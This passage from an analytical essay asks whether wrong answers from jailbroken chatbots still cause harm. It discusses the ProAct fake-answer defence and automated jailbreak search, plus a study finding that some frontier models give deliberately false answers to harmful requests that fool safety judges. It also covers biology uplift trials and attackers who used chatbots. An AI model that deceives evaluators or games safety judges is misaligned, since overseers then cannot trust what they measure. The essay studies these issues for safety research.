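1. A model checks whether the protected chatbot has refused a request on safety grounds. If it has not, the user gets the chatbot's answer as usual.
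2. After a refusal, a second model writes a fake answer. It sees only a short summary of the request, which makes it less likely to write something that really helps.
3. A third model judges whether the fake looks harmful and specific. If it doesn't, the second model revises it, up to a set number of attempts.
4. The user receives the fake in place of the refusal.

Fake answers are mainly aimed at software that tries one jailbreak after another until its own harm judge reports a success. The software keeps trying after a refusal but stops when a fake fools its judge. If a filter catches 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one past the filter (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the filter instead returns fakes for the attempts it catches, and these fool the attacker's judge 90% of the time, each attempt has a 10% chance of a real success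 and an 81% chance of ending the search with a fake. The attacker's chance of ever getting a real answer is then 10 / (10 + 81) = 11%.

Zhao, Peng and colleagues tested the ProAct defence with six models, four automated attacks and four sets of harmful requests. In the best case, it cut the attack success rate from 94% to zero. The average fall ranged from 11 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, which was already hard to jailbreak, to 61 points for the model that benefited most. But the strongest attack still succeeded on 80% of one set of requests against one model, down from 95% without ProAct.

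These rates count a jailbreak as failed if the attacker was fooled, which the researchers can do because they know which answers are fake. An outside tester would not know, and an ordinary harm judge would record most of the fakes as successes. When the researchers gave 100 fakes to a judge based on GPT-5, the average score was 4.52 out of 5, where 5 means full compliance with the harmful request. A chatbot with this defence could therefore have a very high measured jailbreak success rate because the defence was working. If the errors were then divided between the jailbreak and the model, the fakes would look like accuracy lost to the jailbreak, although the model's abilities had not changed.

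The defence has several weaknesses:

- **It acts only after a refusal.** If a jailbreak gets past both the model and its filters, ProAct does nothing and the real answer goes out.
- **Attackers can adapt.** The calculation above assumes that the attacker stops at the first apparent success. One who collects all ten answers and checks them later is back to a 65% chance of having a real one, and a better judge would reduce the number of fakes that work.
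- **People may be harder to fool than software.** Many of the fakes consist of symbols that supposedly contain encoded instructions. A person who tried to decode them would soon discover that they are meaningless.
- **Nobody with expertise checked the fakes.** Zhao, Peng and colleagues relied on the design to keep them harmless and do not report an expert review.

The most serious objection is that fake answers could mislead people with legitimate questions. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about an overdose. A refusal sends the nurse to another source, but the nurse could mistake a convincing fake for a real answer. Zhao, Peng and colleagues report that ProAct had no effect on ordinary use, but they measured this with a test of how well models follow instructions about things like length and format. Models have little reason to refuse such requests, so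 the test hardly tests the part of the system that could mislead someone.

Some models give false answers even without a defence like ProAct. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or otherwise harmless, even when they could refuse. More capable models did this more convincingly. The researchers found no clear reason why some models did this and others did not, even within the same family.

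These answers fooled every text-only judge the researchers tried. A simple detector that reads the model's internal activity was reliable, which suggests that the model processes a deliberate falsehood differently from an honest answer. Outsiders can't run such a detector on a closed model, so they can't easily tell whether a wrong answer is deliberate or due to ignorance.

The distinction helps predict how long the errors will last. Better training data and more capable models should reduce unintentional mistakes, but a more capable model that misleads on purpose may produce errors that are harder to find. Such a model can already produce the correct instructions, so an attacker could get them immediately by finding a jailbreak that makes it answer honestly.

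## Whether wrong instructions still cause harm

A person who jailbreaks a model and gets instructions that don't work has not gained a weapon. Mei et al. and Yan et al. object to counting false answers as successes for this reason. If most alarming answers are useless, published success rates exaggerate the danger, and developers waste effort on blocking jailbreaks that give an attacker nothing. A false answer may help the police, because someone who trusts it loses time and has to buy materials again.

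There are four main objections to the view that wrong instructions are harmless. An answer can be wrong in places and still help the user. A user can correct the errors by asking again. Faulty instructions can injure the user and people nearby. Finally, a model that answers wrongly has still failed to refuse, and a more capable model with the same weakness would give the right answer.

A simple sum helps to compare these arguments. If p is the chance that an attempt works, then

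expected harm = number of attempts × [p × harm from a working attempt + (1 − p) × harm from a failed one]

False answers are harmless only if attempts based on them never succeed and failed attempts hurt nobody. Suppose that a working device injures 20 people on average and that a failed one injures one person half the time. If errors in the instructions cut the chance of success from 60% to 10%, the expected number of injuries per attempt falls by four fifths, from 12.2 to 2.45. That benefit would disappear if convincing answers led five times as many people to try.

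### Twenty steps at 95% accuracy

Long procedures are the best case for the view that errors protect people. If a procedure has 20 steps and the model has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A user who catches and fixes half the errors reduces the error rate per step from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of a correct procedure rises to 0.975²⁰, or 60%. In general,

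chance of a correct procedure = [1 − e × (1 − f)]ⁿ

where e is the error rate per step, f is the share of errors that the user fixes, and n is the number of steps. The table gives the results for 20 steps.

| Accuracy per step | User fixes no errors | User fixes half | User fixes nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |

The user's skill matters as much as the model's accuracy. When 95% of steps are accurate, an expert who fixes nine errors in ten would have a correct procedure 90% of the time, while a novice who fixes none would have one about a third of the time. Exactly one step is wrong in 38% of procedures, so a user who could find and fix a single mistake would have a correct procedure 74% of the time.

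Real errors are not independent. A model that gets one point wrong will probably get the related steps wrong too, which concentrates the errors in fewer answers. In the extreme case, 5% of answers would be wrong at every step and the other 95% would be entirely correct. The average accuracy per step would still be 95%, but the chance of a correct procedure would also be 95%, instead of the 36% expected if errors were independent.

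Users' corrections also cluster. If half of users fix every error and the other half fix none, they fix half the errors on average, but 68% end up with a correct procedure, compared with 60% if corrections were independent. Other dependencies lower the chance of success. For example, steps that are each correct may not work together, as Batalis suspected of the answers NBC News obtained.

### Novices in a laboratory

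The best evidence about what beginners can do with a model's advice comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

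The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They received goals but no procedures, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks used low-risk materials to represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

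The developers' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without those filters and did not test jailbreaks. The table combines the trial's main result with the rates for each task from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
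|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra task) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with models and five without them completed all three core tasks. This result is compatible with models either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

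Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but a very large one seems unlikely for these users and models.

The trial also tests the independence assumption. Active Site describes the chance of completing all three tasks as the product of the chances for each one. But participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so everyone who produced the virus had completed both of those tasks. If success at cloning were independent of success at those two, 2.9% of the group with models (0.16 × 0.18) and 2.2% of the internet group (0.18 × 0.12) would have completed all three. That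 would be about four people in total, but nine completed them.

In the internet group, five of the nine people who produced the virus had also succeeded at cloning, compared with 18% of the whole group. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because some people were better at laboratory work or more persistent, and those who dropped out counted as failing any task they had not finished. Multiplying average success rates underestimates how often the most capable people will complete a long procedure, and they matter most for this kind of risk.

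### Whether wrong advice held the novices back

Bad advice was most visible in the cloning task, which required participants to analyse DNA sequences and choose matching materials. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones.

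The errors seem to have cancelled the models' advantage without leaving their users clearly worse off. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 stages across four tasks, and the group with models was ahead at all but the final stage of cloning, where it was behind by only about two percentage points.

Some evidence suggests that partly correct answers help. Models gave clearer instructions for cell culture, and the group that used them succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further through a procedure may be more likely to finish it eventually. But someone who completes nine of ten stages still has nothing to use, and the trial was too short to show whether the extra progress would have led more people to finish.

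No one knows how many failures were due to bad advice. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors says that finding wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation is an unsolved problem for such studies. A participant could also have failed because of poor technique, a badly worded question or a lack of time.

The models seem to have disappointed the participants who used them. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for that comparison.

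Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can evaluate a model's suggestions and discard the bad ones, while novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. If so, the trial is weak evidence of how much errors would hinder a trained biologist. Its participants also had a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

### A smaller trial and tests without a laboratory

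Model users did better in an earlier pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, but it had only ten participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

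If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. After a second attempt, four of the five people with ChatGPT had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three successes for the other group, but its description of the second attempts adds up to two.

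While designing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound. It often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Anyone standing at the machine could spot this fabrication at once. A wrong DNA sequence is much harder for a beginner to recognise, which may be why errors mattered more in the cloning task than here.

The benefit of models is much clearer when the whole task takes place on a screen. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave eight sets of difficult biology problems to 57 novices, who had up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also did better than experts without models on three of the four sets that allowed this comparison.

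Yet the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. Some novices must therefore have failed to get the best answer from a model, or rejected a correct answer for a wrong one. A model's accuracy can overstate what its user will achieve, even before any laboratory work.

Earlier tests of written attack plans found less benefit. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), an OpenAI study of 100 participants found that GPT-4 produced at most a mild and statistically insignificant improvement. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between plans that people wrote with and without a language model. Both studies used models that are now old, so their results are poor evidence about current models.

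Tests of written plans also can't measure how much an error would matter in practice. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, with help from either Reflection's Beam model or a competing model. Graders checked each plan for 14 elements it would need to succeed in a laboratory, but nobody carried out the plans. The test therefore couldn't measure whether participants would have noticed and fixed mistakes at the bench, or whether they could have followed even a perfect plan. Reflection is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

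### Asking again after a failure

A chatbot can help fix its own bad instructions, which a printed manual can't do. The user describes what went wrong, and the model suggests a cause. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute suggests that models have become very good at this. It found that they were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people solve problems with laboratory experiments. It also found that scientific procedures written by models could be carried out in a real laboratory.

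Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute found beginners with a language model completed difficult laboratory work. This does not necessarily conflict with the trial by Hong and colleagues, where a few novices with models also succeeded. Whether the models helped depends on how many novices would have succeeded without one.

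Suppose each new set of instructions has an independent 36% chance of being correct, as in the example with 20 steps. Someone who tried five of them would have an 89% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.64⁵). But this assumes that the user can carry out each one properly, can tell when it has failed and is able to start again. It also assumes that the model doesn't repeat the same mistake.

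A hacker can often meet these conditions, but laboratory work is slower, and a failure may have many possible causes. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants could try each task as often as they liked for eight weeks, but only about 6% completed the core set. Unlimited retries were not enough for most beginners with mid-2025 models. However, 40% of the participants who had models never sent them a picture, so they may have missed some of the available help.

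Repair is also a poor option when the first mistake can injure the person making it.

### Faulty manuals and injuries

Extremists had access to written instructions of uneven quality long before chatbots. Anne Stenersen, in *The Internet: A Virtual Training Camp?* (2008), found a large amount of training material on jihadist websites but few organised efforts to train people with it. Michael Kenney, in *Beyond the Internet* (2010), argued that bomb-making depends on practical skill that people gain through experience and can't fully learn from online manuals.

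Their research supports the view that even correct instructions often aren't enough on their own. It is less clear how far this applies to a chatbot that answers questions during the work. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremists online, distinguished finding a manual from having a "bomb-making coach". A reliable chatbot could supply some of the practical advice that manuals leave out, though an unreliable one would confidently repeat its mistakes.

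Errors in bomb-making can kill the bomb-maker. In 1970, three members of the Weather Underground, an American militant group, died when a bomb they were building exploded in a New York house, destroying it. An incorrect instruction could cause the same kind of accident in a block of flats, where it would also endanger the neighbours. An attacker's accidental death is still a harm, though the police may see it as a foiled attack.

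Specialists have raised the same concern about chemical weapons. *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons* (Henrys) describes an investigation in which reporters from the British radio station LBC got around the chatbot's restrictions. Experts judged that Grok's guidance on one toxin could cause serious harm, including accidental poisoning of the user. Their warning does not mean the instructions were wrong, since a correct procedure for making a poison is also dangerous. LBC does not report that anyone followed the instructions.

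Ordinary chatbot advice has led to a documented injury, with no sign of a jailbreak. In a 2025 case report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk described a man who wanted to remove table salt from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced it with a toxic chemical for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital.

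The doctors did not have his conversation, so they could not confirm what ChatGPT had told him. When they asked a version of it a similar question, it named the same chemical without a specific health warning. The substitution makes sense for some uses other than food, so the answer may have been correct for those uses but dangerous when applied to food. The man was not trying to harm anyone or make anything dangerous. Someone following instructions for an explosive or a poison would have even less margin for such a misunderstanding.

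### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Several people have consulted chatbots before carrying out or allegedly preparing violence. Their conversations are good evidence of what they asked and what the chatbots answered. It is much harder to establish whether the answers changed what they did, because nobody knows what they would have done without those answers.

On 1 January 2025, a US Army Special Forces soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, just before it exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, investigators' logs showed that he had used ChatGPT to find guidance on explosives and evading the police.

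The records therefore show that he sought technical help from a chatbot, but not that the explosion depended on it. He had military training and could have searched for the same information elsewhere. To find out what the chatbot contributed, an investigator would have to match specific answers to specific parts of the device, then check whether the man already knew that information.

Ben Banham went on trial in Essex after police found a homemade explosive device in his flat in March 2026. Police evacuated 80 properties, and an army bomb disposal unit disarmed the device. Banham admitted possessing it but denied intending to endanger life or cause serious damage. At a hearing that September, prosecutors showed the jury his conversations with ChatGPT, according to Columbia Gorge News.

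Banham told ChatGPT about his preparations for a disaster and his frustration with the law on self-defence. It told him that he was not paranoid and had "the right mindset". The prosecutor said he accepted its encouragement while ignoring words of caution from people close to him. Columbia Gorge News does not report that the chatbot gave him bomb-making instructions, so there is no basis for attributing the device or any faults in it to ChatGPT.

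The judge warned jurors not to believe anything ChatGPT had said about British law. Bad legal advice can be harmful even if the user never asks for a procedure, and encouragement is neither technically correct nor incorrect. Fact-checking the answers would miss both dangers. The evacuation also shows that a device can disrupt many people's lives without exploding.

Technical accuracy matters little in some other cases too. Security Management describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, the family of a wounded child sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave the attacker information and guidance and acted as a trusted confidant. These allegations don't establish that the attack would not have happened without ChatGPT.

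Interviews and tests suggest that interest in technical help is growing. According to DW, members of the Nigerian extremist group Boko Haram told Cambridge researchers that the group used chatbots to design explosive devices and solve problems with weapons. Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests based on real cases to 27 models and classed 32% of the answers as genuinely usable. The share rose to 42% when the requests claimed to be for research. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives. DW does not describe any practical test of the answers.

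Experts disagree about how much this changes. Hadley argues that models let people with little time or ability get further in less time. Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, expects more attacks that involve AI but doubts that it will make them more successful. Planning could get faster without attacks succeeding more often, because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the instructions.

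The number of attempts is the most uncertain part of the calculation. Alexander Ghionis, a researcher on AI and chemical weapons at the University of Sussex, told LBC that fluent, confident descriptions can raise "perceived feasibility much faster than real feasibility". A false answer could plausibly do harm this way, by persuading someone to start who would otherwise have given up. But Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online extremism, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists.

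### What a failed safeguard predicts

The remaining objection applies even if nobody follows the instructions. A wrong answer from a jailbroken model is still evidence that its safeguards can fail, and the developer can't rely on the next model being just as inaccurate. In the example with 20 steps, increasing the accuracy per step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of a fully correct procedure from 36% to 82% for a user who corrects no errors, even if the jailbreak stays the same.

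Zhu and colleagues found that the strongest jailbreaks only slightly reduced the accuracy of capable models, so better models are likely to give better answers if the same weakness remains. This is a good reason to record every bypass, including those that produce nonsense. Safeguards can improve too, and most models refused when the BBC repeated its jailbreaks. This is less reassuring for models that anyone can download, because a developer can't withdraw or repair copies that people already have.

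Developers can record every bypass without treating every false answer as equally dangerous. Someone estimating how many people could build a weapon with today's models should give much more weight to answers that work and consider who would use the models. Mei and colleagues are right that a raw success rate is a poor estimate of that number, but that does not mean developers can ignore the answers that fail.

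The METR post estimates that recent safeguards against questions about weapons took teams of engineers months to develop, and recommends that companies build them before trials find a clear need. The trial by Hong and colleagues took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. If developers waited for a trial to prove that novices could use a model's instructions, more capable models would probably be available before they had the result.

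Harm would not necessarily increase in proportion to ability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a fivefold benefit from models in a future trial would correspond to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only a judgement, and forecasters had overestimated how many novices would succeed in the trial by Hong and colleagues. But even a doubling would be serious for an event that could kill many people.
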